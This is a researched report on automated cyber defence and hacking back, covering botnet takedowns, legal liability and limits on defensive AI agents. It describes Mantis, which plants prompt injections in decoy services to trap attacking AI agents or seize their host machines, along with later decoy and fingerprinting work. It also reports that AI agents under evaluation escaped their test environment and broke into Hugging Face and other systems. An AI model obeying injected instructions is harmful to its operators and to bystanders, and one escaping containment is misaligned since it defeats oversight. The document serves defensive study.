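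French police and the security company Sekoia.io had found a way to make the PlugX malware delete itself. The Justice Department states that tests showed no effect on the computers' legitimate functions. In 2024, the FBI changed routers' firewall rules to keep Russian intelligence out, and owners could undo the change. According to the Justice Department, owners could also restore the old settings after the 2026 router operation by using the reset button.

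The FBI avoided the problem of mistaken attribution because it didn't need to know who was behind an attack. It looked for a specific malicious program or setting and treated the owner of each machine as a victim. A company that wants to disable whatever is attacking it has a harder task, because an action that would be right against the attacker's own server could be wrong against a hijacked one.

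The lack of reported harm is encouraging, but the reports come from the government that ran the operations. If the PlugX command broke none of the 4,258 machines, the true rate of damage is probably below about 0.07%. That assumes someone would have noticed and reported each failure. According to SecurityWeek, the owners did not know about the operation while it was running. The FBI notified them through their internet providers, but someone whose computer had failed months earlier might not have linked the failure to the operation.

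These operations were also slow. The hacking groups broke in during January and February 2021, and the FBI removed their remaining web shells in April. Removing PlugX took nine warrants over more than four months. The operations are therefore good evidence that people can safely make a small, well-tested change to strangers' machines, but not that software could do so during an attack.

The benefit can be large because it extends well beyond the machines involved. In November 2026, the authorities removed malware called Gootloader from more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites. According to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), criminals had used the malware in ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims, who lost about $28.8 million, an average of roughly $650,000 each. If cleaning 100 servers prevented one such attack,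 it would be worth doing even with several thousand dollars of damage to every server.

### Turning an AI attacker against its operator

Defenders have a new way to counter-hack when the attacker is an AI agent, because the agent reads whatever its target sends back. If that text contains instructions, the agent may follow them, a weakness called prompt injection. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, an automated defence that exploits this weakness.

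Mantis places fake services with obvious flaws alongside the real ones. When a visitor exploits a fake service, Mantis hides instructions in the reply where a human reader wouldn't normally see them. In one of its two settings, the instructions lead an attacking AI agent into an endless maze of invented folders, which wastes the operator's time and money. In the other, the only one that counts as counter-hacking, they induce the agent to give the defender control of the computer the agent is running on.

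Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three attacking agents, which ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were three practice machines with simple flaws. Mantis achieved its goal in about 95.4% of the runs, and the attackers succeeded in less than 3%. Without Mantis, the best agent broke in at least nine times out of ten. The simple flaws were meant to make the test harder for Mantis, since an agent that quickly finds the real flaw never reaches the fake one.

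In the test, Mantis turned 95.4% of attacks against the attacker. Every visitor was an attacker, so this figure doesn't measure how often Mantis would strike the wrong party.

The maze worked almost as well as the counter-attack. When both used the same fake file server, attackers broke into the real machine in five of 150 runs against the maze and none of 150 against the counter-attack, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the counter-attack prevents about three more break-ins per 100 attacks. Assuming that wrongly taking over a stranger's computer does as much harm as a break-in, and that wrongly sending someone into the maze does almost none, the counter-attack is then the better choice only when the defender is more than about 97% sure that the visitor is an attacker. The threshold would be lower if taking over the attacker's computer also protected other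 targets, which the experiment didn't measure.

### Who would Mantis hit by mistake?

Because the agent itself opens the connection, Mantis reaches the computer on which the agent is running commands, whereas a defender who relies on logs may find only a relay that passes its traffic along. But the computer running the agent may belong to someone other than the intruder. If the intruder has installed the agent on a hacked university server, Mantis will take over that server.

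The visitor may also be harmless. Pasquini and colleagues treat exploiting a fake service as a sign of malicious intent. This is reasonable for their fake website, where the visitor has to break through a login page, but less convincing for their fake file server, which reacts when someone logs in anonymously. Some genuine file servers are meant for anonymous public access, so an AI agent collecting public documents could trigger a counter-attack. So could a tester the company had hired to look for weaknesses.

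Some attacking agents may not be doing what their operator intended. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents weren't defending anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also entered other outsiders' systems. A capable agent with permission to attack one target may therefore go on to attack others.

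As Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge, a careful criminal can run an attacking agent on a sealed-off computer that contains nothing of value. Counter-attacks may therefore do the most damage to careless operators and hijacked machines. Pasquini and colleagues tested their method only on isolated systems and noted the legal and ethical problems of using it elsewhere.

### Later work on AI attackers

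Two years later, some of the same researchers took a different approach in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026). They observe that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. They also describe methods that take over the attacker's machine, including the active form of Mantis, as "not generally applicable" because they can amount to hacking back.

Their new system acts only on the defender's own machines. It offers an attacking agent bait, such as credentials, but requires it to fill in forms first. The system uses the answers to identify the agent's AI model from among 15, and is right about 90% of the time. A separate test identified the software around the model in 92% of runs. Identifying these tools doesn't solve the attribution problem, because many people use the same model and a defender who hacks back needs to know whose computer the agent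 is running on.

Other traps work without entering anybody's computer. *Rouxii* (2026) describes a defence that exploits language models' biases and limited memory and reportedly protected all 11 practice machines in its tests, mostly without planted instructions. These successes may not last. Rouxii is itself an attacking agent, and when its developers gave it clues for spotting decoys, it identified 97% of a set of publicly available ones, compared with 19% without the clues. *Optional Traps* (2026) adds that few studies compare such deception with an equally secure system that has no traps, so it is often unclear how much the traps contribute.

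### Should defenders hack back?

The main argument for counter-hacking is that attackers have little to lose. If a company blocks an attack, the attacker can try again from another machine or against another company. Luke Alsip, a US Navy Reserve officer who founded a project to promote modern privateering, makes this case in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering*. Prosecutors need an investigation, an indictment and an extradition, which hostile countries rarely grant. Alsip wants the government to license private companies to strike back and let them keep part of the money they recover.

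One consultant who opposes private counter-hacking still thinks the case for it is better than critics admit. The US government estimates that Americans lost more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled fraud in 2025. Some countries leave requests for legal help unanswered for years, and others warn the suspects. Seizing the criminals' servers and domains works, but the criminals rebuild within weeks.

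Whether counter-hacking is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it protects other people. Suppose an attack would do a company 100 units of harm. Blocking it prevents 90, and disabling the attacking machine as well prevents the other 10. If disabling the wrong machine does 500 units of harm, the company needs to be more than 500/510, or about 98%, sure that it has the right one. Giving triple weight to harm done to strangers raises that threshold to more than 99%. But if the machine controls attacks on many other companies, and disabling it saves them 1,000 units, the threshold without the extra weight falls to about 33%.

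A company defending only itself rarely has a good reason to counter-hack. An operation against a machine that controls thousands of others might be justified, but only if the attacker can't soon replace that machine. The case for counter-hacking is much weaker when criminals can rebuild within weeks, which is also why ordinary seizures have disappointing results.

Schneier objects that hacking back is revenge, not defence. People accused of a crime have a right to defend themselves and to be presumed innocent, and a counter-hack punishes them before anyone has found them guilty. Alsip proposes an office that would vet companies and approve targets in advance, and a US presidential memorandum of August 2026 requires written approval for each operation in a similar programme. Such approval partly answers the charge of vigilantism. But a judge also approved the No-IP seizure, and approval prevents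 mistakes only if the approver hears from someone who knows what could go wrong.

Alsip also expects modern technology to keep collateral damage low, but doesn't offer figures. The consultant's essay is more pessimistic and cites NotPetya, a state's attack on users of Ukrainian tax software that did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. NotPetya was not a defensive operation, and it doesn't justify assuming that a careful counter-hack would do nearly as much damage. NotPetya is better evidence of the danger of self-spreading tools like Welchia than of the danger of deleting one file on one server.

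Even a correctly chosen target may have innocent people inside it. The same essay cites UN estimates that about 220,000 people were in Southeast Asian scam compounds as of 2023, many of them victims of trafficking. If a defender cuts off a compound's connection, the people forced to work there may be the first to suffer.

Counter-hacking could also cause errors of omission elsewhere. Security teams in different countries share information about attacks because they expect others to use it for defence. If they suspect that an American company will use it to attack someone, they may share less, and defenders will miss attacks they would otherwise have caught. This is a prediction, as is Alsip's claim that counter-hacking would deter attackers, and neither essay has data to test its prediction.

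### Giving the decision to an AI

An AI could eliminate the delay in operations like the FBI's. But much of that time went into testing, and skipping the tests would remove the main reason to trust the result. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that organisations may delegate decisions to AI agents that aren't reliable enough, either for speed or because there are too many agents to supervise. An attacker may then be able to trick a defensive agent into causing damage.

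Counter-hacking could make such a trick quite simple. An intruder who wants to shut down a hospital could launch a conspicuous attack from one of the hospital's computers and let the target's AI disable that computer. This resembles Enriquez's experiment with Defender, except that the hospital never chose the defence and can't switch it off. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (Kott, 2023) already treats harm to a friendly computer as a risk for an agent that runs on the system it protects. An agent acting on a stranger's system would have far less information about it.

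As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI counter-hacking on its own outside an experiment. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes several attacks that used AI and agents that escaped from tests, but no AI that struck back at an attacker. Governments could be using AI this way in secret. The same article mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations, which differ from counter-hacking but require similar abilities.

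Nobody has published an error rate for autonomous counter-hacking, and one would be hard to measure. To be reasonably confident that fewer than 2% of an AI's counter-hacks were wrong, researchers would need to see about 150 in a row without a mistake. They would also have to find out who owned each computer and what else had stopped working on it.

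## How does the law treat wrongful blocks and wrongful actions?

A US antivirus company that wrongly blocks a harmless program is usually safe from lawsuits. If the company breaks into a stranger's computer to stop an attack, it commits a crime, even if it is right about the attack. The legal outcome depends more often on whose property an action affects and whether the owner agreed than on whether the action is filtering or active response. Congress passed the main US statutes before AI agents could act alone, so how they apply to such agents is partly uncertain.

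### When security software blocks a program

Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects against lawsuits over blocking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Court Dismisses Suit by Alleged Malware Vendor* (2007) explains that it covers anyone who acts "in good faith to restrict access to" material they consider objectionable. It also covers companies that give others the technical means to restrict access, but that part doesn't mention good faith.

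*Zango v. Kaspersky* tested this rule. Zango offered videos and games to people who agreed to see advertisements while they browsed. Kaspersky's antivirus software blocked Zango's programs, and Zango sued. A federal appeals court ruled for Kaspersky in an opinion by Judge Rymer (2009), because security software gives customers the technical means to restrict access. The court didn't need to decide whether Zango's programs were harmful, so Kaspersky would probably have won even if the block had been a false positive.

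After this decision, makers of such software had "near limitless immunity", according to the law firm Cooley's commentary *Ninth Circuit Restricts Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content*. Judge Raymond Fisher, who heard the case, had warned that a company could abuse the immunity to block a competitor.

In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, both companies sold security software, and Malwarebytes began to label Enigma's programs "potentially unwanted" and quarantine them. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes did this to take its customers. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit held that the legal immunity for blocking objectionable software doesn't cover software that a company finds objectionable for anticompetitive reasons. A lower court dismissed the case on its merits in 2021, but the Ninth Circuit revived part of it in 2023, reasoning that calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" can be a factual claim,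 which a court can find to be false.

*As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help* (2021), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the 2019 ruling "terrible" and points out that it led to two more years of litigation. If any rival can start an expensive lawsuit by alleging a bad motive, security companies may let doubtful programs through. But without the ruling's limit on immunity, a security company could remove a competitor's product from every customer's computer and owe nothing. The limit seems a reasonable compromise, since most makers of malware don't sell antivirus software and so couldn't sue as rivals.

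Section 230's immunity can extend beyond filtering to some active responses, such as quarantining an installed program, which changes the customer's machine. It probably doesn't protect a company that wrongly isolates a server or disables an employee's account, because neither a server nor an account is objectionable material. Courts don't appear to have decided such a case.

EU law is stricter about careless filters. A 2019 directive requires large video and music platforms to try to block works that rightsholders have identified. Poland challenged the rule, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld it, provided that filters adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. A filter would probably fail that test if it blocked lawful videos as often as Content ID flagged them in Bechtold and colleagues' audit.

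### Why hosts remove first

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives websites that host users' material a *safe harbour*. A host isn't liable for a user's copyright infringement that it didn't know about, provided it removes the material promptly after a valid notice. A host that ignores the notice can lose this protection, and a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

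A host loses very little by removing lawful material, and the statute protects it if it removes the material in good faith, informs the user and handles any objection properly. If the host loses 100 units by ignoring a valid notice and nothing by removing material wrongly, its private action threshold is zero. It would leave up material that is as likely as not to be lawful only if it lost as much from a wrongful removal as from ignoring a valid notice.

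The user can object with a counter-notice, which must include a name, an address and a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. The host forwards it to the complainant and must restore the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the complainant sues. Lawful material can therefore stay offline for two weeks or more even if the user follows the procedure correctly. That delay may not matter much for a holiday video, but it could make an election advertisement worthless.

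Anyone who sends a takedown notice can be liable for damages and legal fees, but only if they knowingly misrepresent that the material infringes copyright. In 2007, Universal had YouTube remove a 29-second video of Stephanie Lenz's small child dancing to a Prince song. Lenz sent a counter-notice, YouTube restored the video, and she sued Universal. In *Lenz v. Universal*, the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, but needs only an honest belief that the use is unlawful, even if that belief is unreasonable.

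This rule is hard to apply to software that sends notices automatically. A company may know that about 4% of its notices name the wrong material, as in the sample that Urban and colleagues examined, but not know which ones. It then has no false belief about any particular notice, and is arguably at less legal risk than a company that checked a notice, saw the error and sent it anyway. In its original opinion, the court suggested that computer algorithms could be an acceptable way to consider fair use. It dropped that passage from the amended opinion in 2016, so it is still unclear how much an automated sender has to check.

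These rules cover only copyright. The complaint that took down itch.io alleged phishing and went to the registrar as well as the site, so itch.io had no statutory right to file a counter-notice or to be restored by a deadline.

The EU's Digital Services Act also makes hosts responsible for illegal material that they know about and leave up, but it gives users more help when a removal is wrong. A host must give the user clear, specific reasons and say whether it used automated tools. All but the smallest online platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and may not decide those complaints by software alone. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions aren't binding. Platforms must also suspend people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices.

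Users can claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of these duties, and regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But a platform that removes a lawful post, explains why and restores it on appeal has usually complied. The duties therefore do more to shorten wrongful removals than to prevent them, and they don't always shorten them. Yassmine Boussihmed, the Dutch shop owner, was locked out of Instagram for about four months, and the only reason given was "account integrity", which is hard to reconcile with a duty to be specific.

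### Whose computers may a defender alter?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US anti-hacking law, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or intentionally damaging one by knowingly sending code or commands. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, explain that the ban applies regardless of motive, so a company that disables an attacker's server breaks the same law as the attacker. Bystanders can also sue for damages.

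It is less clear whether an AI's mistake is intentional. Raghavan and colleagues describe an agent that scans its company's network and treats a hijacked switch as another device to test. If the agent follows the attacker through that switch to someone else's machines, the company may face criminal and civil claims, and the agent's autonomy is no defence in itself. A company that told its agent to attack outside machines clearly intended the access. Intent would be harder to prove if the company had confined the agent to its own network and could not have expected it to leave. Under the statute, a company could therefore be punished for deliberately hacking its attacker but not for carelessly hacking a third party.

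The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows a company to operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on somebody else's with written consent. The definition covers almost anything that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat, but it excludes a measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system whose owner hasn't agreed.

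Isolating one's own server fits this definition even when it cuts off customers, because their computers still work. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice, 2024) adds that minor effects on other networks are acceptable, but unauthorised access is not, even if it does no substantial harm. A helpful worm like Welchia would not qualify, because it enters other people's computers without authorisation. Mantis's endless maze would probably qualify because it runs on the defender's own machine, but its other setting would not, because it takes over the attacker's computer.

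Permission to operate a defensive measure doesn't by itself protect a company from lawsuits if the measure goes wrong. According to the same guidance, the Act requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over monitoring and information sharing that follow its rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) also lists "implementing protective actions" as protected. The guidance is more convincing because it ties each protection to a particular section, so a company shouldn't rely on the Act to defeat a claim over a wrongful isolation. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI.

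As of early December 2026, the Act is in force under a stopgap that expires on 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). It had expired in September 2025, and Congress renewed it retroactively in February 2026 (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Senator Rand Paul will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

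The Congressional Research Service warns that without the Act, the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". This seems exaggerated, since companies sold such services before 2015 and kept selling them when the Act expired in 2025. Another lapse would more likely lead companies to share less information and miss more attacks. It would not legalise counter-hacking, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no expiry date.

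Companies can also ask a court for permission to act against an attacker's infrastructure. Microsoft used an emergency court order in 2020 to disable the addresses that controlled a criminal network called Trickbot, and in 2026 Google took down dozens of domains belonging to IPIDEA, a network that let attackers hide behind other people's connections. Raghavan and colleagues consider this route low-risk, and it is for the company, but innocent users of the targeted service are protected only if the judge learns about them, as the No-IP case showed.

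### The US programme for private operations

On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, that lets private companies do some of what the anti-hacking law forbids. It sets up a programme in which vetted US companies may spy on, disrupt or destroy the systems of foreign criminal groups. The companies act on behalf of the government, under two directors from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

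The directors must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. This prevents an AI, or a person, from choosing a new target in the middle of an attack. But the directors approve the operation as a whole rather than each command, and the memorandum sets no limit on the number of machines in one operation, so a company might get a single approval for thousands.

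Several of the other safeguards are weaker than summaries suggest. The memorandum allows the two departments to demand a bond of at least $1 million but doesn't require them to, although Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes the bond as a requirement. A company forfeits the bond if it breaks its contract with the government, but the memorandum doesn't direct the money to people the company has harmed. Even if it did, $1 million divided among as many machines as the FBI cleaned in the PlugX operation would come to about $235 each.

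The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force under international law. "Likely" leaves room for considerable risk, since few people would call a death likely if there were a 5% chance that a target server also supported a hospital ward. The memorandum also doesn't forbid such operations altogether, only their approval by these two officials.

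A company that finds it has exceeded the approved limits must stop, limit the effects and notify the government. The memorandum's examples are the unintentional targeting of an American, a system in the United States or a system that an American controls. These are only examples, so the duty would also cover a hijacked router in Brazil if the approval excluded it. But the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell the router's owner, repair the device or pay for it.

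The memorandum also requires officials to presume that a foreign group is independent of any government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. This presumption reduces errors of omission, because criminals can't escape merely by having vague links to a state. It also makes a company more likely to attack a foreign government's hackers by mistake, and that government may retaliate.

The memorandum neither mentions nor excludes AI agents. It tells the centre that runs the programme to "utilize automation to streamline Program elements", which could mean no more than processing applications faster. *License to Hack?* (2026), from Crowell & Moring, the law firm where Raghavan and colleagues work, interprets this as encouraging automation. It warns that an AI agent is more likely to exceed its approved limits, and could do so faster than people can supervise it. The detailed procedures could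 still forbid such agents, but part of the framework is in a classified annex.

The procedures were due by 11 October. On 15 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was preparing to appoint the programme's leaders, and that payment and legal protection for companies remained unsettled. Payment matters for errors because a company paid for each operation would have a reason to find more targets. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of an operation under the programme.

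### Japan's alternative

Japan's parliament passed a law on active cyber defence in May 2025. It lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces, but not companies, enter and disable computers used in serious attacks, including computers abroad. An independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance, but if there is no time, officials may act first and inform the commission afterwards. Officials must consult the foreign minister before acting on a computer abroad. The law takes effect in stages, with full operation planned for 2027.

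An independent commission is a better check on wrongful action than directors who approve operations in their own programme. The US memorandum is stricter about urgent cases because it contains no exception to prior written approval. Japan's exception reduces the risk of acting too late, but it applies when officials have had the least time to find out what else a computer does.

Japanese law also makes it clearer who should pay. People can claim compensation from the state when officials negligently and unlawfully harm them, but foreigners can do so only if their own country gives Japanese citizens the same right. The owner of a hijacked computer abroad might therefore receive no compensation.

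### Who pays when an AI defence harms a bystander?

Suppose an AI agent wrongly isolates a company's server and an online shop that depends on it loses a day's sales. The shop could blame the company that deployed the agent, the vendor that sold it or the developer of the underlying model. Raghavan and colleagues think the organisation that deployed an agent, the software's developer and the network's operator could all be liable for its unauthorised actions. But the shop may find it hard to recover its losses from any of them.

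If the shop has a contract with the company, its claim depends mainly on the contract's terms, and many contracts limit compensation for outages. Without a contract, the shop would have to show negligence. Many US states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the shop could fail even if everyone agreed the agent had made a careless mistake. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act wouldn't help either, because the company was authorised to disconnect its own server.

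The company may then try to recover its own losses from the vendor. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage, which Delta said cost it more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that their contract limited its liability to a far smaller sum. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims including gross negligence and computer trespass. Large customers may therefore sometimes avoid such a limit, but a small shop is unlikely to pay for years of litigation.

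A bystander has a stronger claim if the agent breaks into their computer, but most civil claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require at least $5,000 in losses within a year. A household with a broken router usually wouldn't reach that amount on its own. The Act also rules out claims for negligent software design, which protects a vendor that built the agent carelessly. The household may have other claims, such as trespass, but it first has to find out who broke the router.

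The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make some vendors pay for harm caused by defective products. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. People harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was careless. They can claim for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a household could claim for a ruined computer. The directive doesn't cover businesses or lost sales, so it wouldn't help a shop.

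The US programme leaves the largest gap. Cooley says it is unclear whether companies in the programme could use an exemption for law enforcement to defeat a bystander's lawsuit. Crowell & Moring conclude that the memorandum doesn't appear to protect these companies from civil claims. Foreign law still applies, so a company could face prosecution in the country where the target is. But a bystander there would have trouble collecting from the US government, because the main statute governing the government's liability for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad and harm done by contractors.

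### Which error is cheaper?

Like the server owner whose customers bore most of the harm of an outage, a company in the US programme has a reason to act too readily. If only one victim in ten recovers their losses, the company expects to pay for only about a tenth of the harm it does to bystanders. Requiring written approval could prevent some of the resulting mistakes, but the officials who give it don't pay for those mistakes either.

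Outside the programme, US law instead pushes companies towards inaction. The risk of prison so far outweighs the benefit of a counter-hack that a company should almost never attempt one, even in the rare case where it would prevent far more harm than it caused. Failing to help strangers carries little legal risk. Under the 2015 Act, for example, receiving a warning about a threat doesn't create a duty to act on it. A strong legal preference for omission makes sense here because defenders know so little about other people's computers.

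On a company's own network, the legal pressure is more mixed. Stolen customer data can bring fines and lawsuits, whereas a short outage usually leads to complaints and refunds. This encourages the company to isolate servers too readily, but it also loses sales during an outage, which gives it a reason for restraint even without legal penalties. Hosts and registrars that handle complaints about other people's material face more pressure towards wrongful action, because they can avoid liability by removing the material while someone else bears the loss.

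## Which limits reduce wrongful actions, and what do they cost?

An organisation can limit its defensive software without waiting for a court or regulator, for example by requiring stronger evidence before the software acts or capping the number of accounts it may disable in an hour. Every such limit also prevents or delays some justified actions. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of attack (p) exceeds H/(H + B), where H is the harm from acting when there is no attack and B is the benefit of acting when there is one. The common limits change different parts of this calculation.

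| Limit | What it changes | Attacks it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence cut-off | Raises the p needed to act | Attacks that resemble normal work |
| Weaker action first | Lowers H, and usually B too | Attacks that the weaker action doesn't stop |
| Automatic expiry | Lowers H by limiting how long a mistake lasts | Intruders who wait |
| Tested reversal | Lowers H by making repair quicker | Attacks that only an irreversible action would stop |
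| Exempt accounts | Avoids the actions with the highest H | Attacks through those accounts |
| Cap on accounts or machines | Lowers H when one mistake repeats | Attacks through many accounts at once |
| Human approval | Adds a second estimate of p, and a delay | Fast attacks, and any that the reviewer wrongly dismisses |

### Stricter cut-offs and gentler actions

Suppose raising the isolation cut-off from 80% to 95% loses two justified isolations for every wrongful one it avoids. The stricter cut-off is then better only if a wrongful isolation does more than twice as much harm as a justified one prevents. That is probably true of a busy server but not of an office laptop, so a single cut-off will be wrong for many machines.

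A gentler action can avoid much of the harm. For a suspected password attack, Kang and colleagues suggest slowing logins, asking for a second proof of identity or blocking only the source, instead of revoking everyone's credentials.

Suppose that slowing the busy server's file access does 20 units of harm if there is no attack and prevents 60 if there is one, while isolating the server does 500 units of harm if there is no attack and prevents 100 if there is one. Slowing access is better than doing nothing if the probability of an attack is above 25%. Isolating the server is better than doing nothing if the probability is above 83%. But once slowing access is an option, the threshold for isolation rises to 92%, because isolation risks 480 more units of harm than slowing access and prevents only 40 more.

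*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) compares narrow emergency interventions in blockchain systems, such as freezing one account, with broad ones, such as halting a whole network. In the 52 best-documented cases, narrow interventions had a mean containment success of 43.5% and a median containment time of 90 minutes, compared with 40.4% and 114 minutes for broad ones. These results mildly favor narrow interventions, but people probably choose them when the problem itself is narrow, so the results don't show that a narrow intervention would have worked in the other cases.

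### Expiry and reversal

Automatic expiry helps most with mistakes that nobody notices. If wrongly isolating a server causes 100 units of harm an hour and staff would take five hours to discover it, ending the isolation after one hour lowers H from 500 to 100 and the threshold from 83% to 50%. But an intruder whose program is still on the server can wait for the hour to pass. If that defeated the protection in three of every ten real attacks, B would fall from 100 to 70 and the threshold would rise to 59%.

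Containment can also end by accident. Some companies run software that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that this software could re-enable an account during an attack, just after Defender has disabled it.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that repairs failing online services, which is a different task from stopping attackers. A language model proposes repairs, and the system tries each one on a simulated copy of the services. The system then carries out a repair on its own only if its confidence that it can undo the repair is high enough. Otherwise, it asks a person.

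The system also estimates how much each repair could disrupt. For every service that depends on the target, it multiplies the service's traffic by the probability that the repair will degrade it, then adds up the results. It labels the total low, medium or high by comparing it with 50 past incidents, about a third of which fall in each group. Because the labels are relative, the least dangerous third would count as low even if nearly all the past repairs were dangerous. Traffic is also an imperfect guide to importance, since an important service such as payroll may receive few requests.

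People have better reason to trust that an action can be reversed if someone has tried reversing it. Kang and colleagues propose that staff rehearse each reversal, and that the agent lose its authority to take the action if the rehearsal fails or takes too long. Until staff fix the problem, the response to any attack that calls for that action has to wait for a person.

### Exempting critical accounts

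Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises customers not to exempt accounts, devices or addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft argues elsewhere that harmless events are rarer on critical systems, so an alert there is more likely to be real. This is plausible for a server that does one fixed job. The argument justifies a higher estimate of p, but H may be hundreds of times as large as for a laptop.

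Attackers look for powerful accounts, so a company that exempts 1% of its accounts from automatic action may be exempting far more than 1% of the attacks against it.

According to Microsoft's setup instructions, attack disruption acts without approval even on groups of devices set to automation levels with names such as "require approval for all folders". A company that chooses one of these levels might wrongly assume that isolating a device also needs human approval. Only the level called "No automated response" exempts the devices from attack disruption, and it also switches off automated investigation of them.

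### A cap of five accounts an hour

Suppose a defensive AI system may disable at most five accounts an hour. Locking out an innocent user does 5 units of harm, and disabling an account that an attacker controls prevents 100. Without the cap, a faulty rule that locks out 1,000 employees does 5,000 units of harm. With the cap, the rule locks out five employees in the first hour, doing 25 units of harm, before a person stops it.

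Suppose an attacker does hold 50 accounts. The defence disables five immediately and leaves 45 active until a person lifts the cap an hour later. If the delay loses half the benefit of disabling those 45, the loss is 2,250 units. The cap saves 4,975 units when the alarm is false, so it is worth having if fewer than about 69% of such mass alarms are real.

This calculation assumes that somebody responds within the hour. If nobody does, the defence takes nine hours to disable all 50 accounts, and the attacker may need only one of them.

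An attacker who knows about the cap could also sacrifice five unimportant accounts to use it up. Disabling the most powerful accounts first would make this less useful, and so would asking the users of the remaining suspicious accounts for a second proof of identity.

A cap also counts every account the same, however important it is. In Enriquez's lockout of 18 accounts, a cap would have left 13 working for the first hour, but the administrator's account might still have been among the first five locked.

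### An operating domain for defences

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve each one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that an accountable person define in advance which reversible actions the machine may take without waiting for approval. All other actions would require approval or be unavailable.

SecODD, a proposal Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, develops a similar idea in more detail, borrowed from self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which it may drive itself. SecODD defines a defence's domain by assets, times, data and actions. The table gives Kang and colleagues' example for a company.

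| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test machines and isolated test accounts | Live administrative roles and customer-facing services |
| Times | Normal supervised operation and approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations and software releases |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data and trade secrets |
| Actions | Observe, alert, slow down traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation |

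The domain consists of permitted combinations of action, target and circumstances, so an agent might be allowed to isolate a test machine on an ordinary day but not during a migration. The company can also define exceptions, such as temporarily letting the agent isolate a live server when there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check has found the system's own components trustworthy.

SecODD has three tiers of autonomy. In the advisory tier, the agent only proposes actions. In the reversible tier, it may act if staff can undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact tier, it may take actions such as revoking credentials, but the company needs formal authorisation, independent testing and the means to pay for damage.

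Kang and colleagues apply this to the file migration that an agent mistakes for ransomware. The agent is in the reversible tier when it isolates the server. An audit then checks four things:

1. Was the action inside the domain? No, because nobody had entered the migration in it.
2. Are the records complete enough to reconstruct what happened? Yes.
3. Could a qualified person have intervened in time? Yes.
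4. Had staff rehearsed the reversal? Yes.

Customers lost the service even though three of the four controls passed. According to the audit, the company was mostly responsible because it had not connected the agent to its schedule of planned changes. Kang and colleagues recommend that the agent drop to the advisory tier whenever that schedule is missing, and that it require two independent signs of ransomware before isolating anything. They also recommend suspending its authority if it keeps making mistakes on the same kind of critical machine.

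These results are illustrative, because Kang and colleagues did not measure how many wrongful actions SecODD would prevent on a real network.

The main drawback is that attackers can exploit the gaps in the domain. If a company does maintenance throughout every weekend, its agent can advise but not act for 48 of the week's 168 hours (29%). An intruder who corrupted the change schedule might be able to turn off automatic containment altogether.

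### Earning authority in audit mode

A company can test a defence in audit mode before letting it act. The software records what it would have done, staff handle incidents as usual, and analysts later check whether each proposed action was right.

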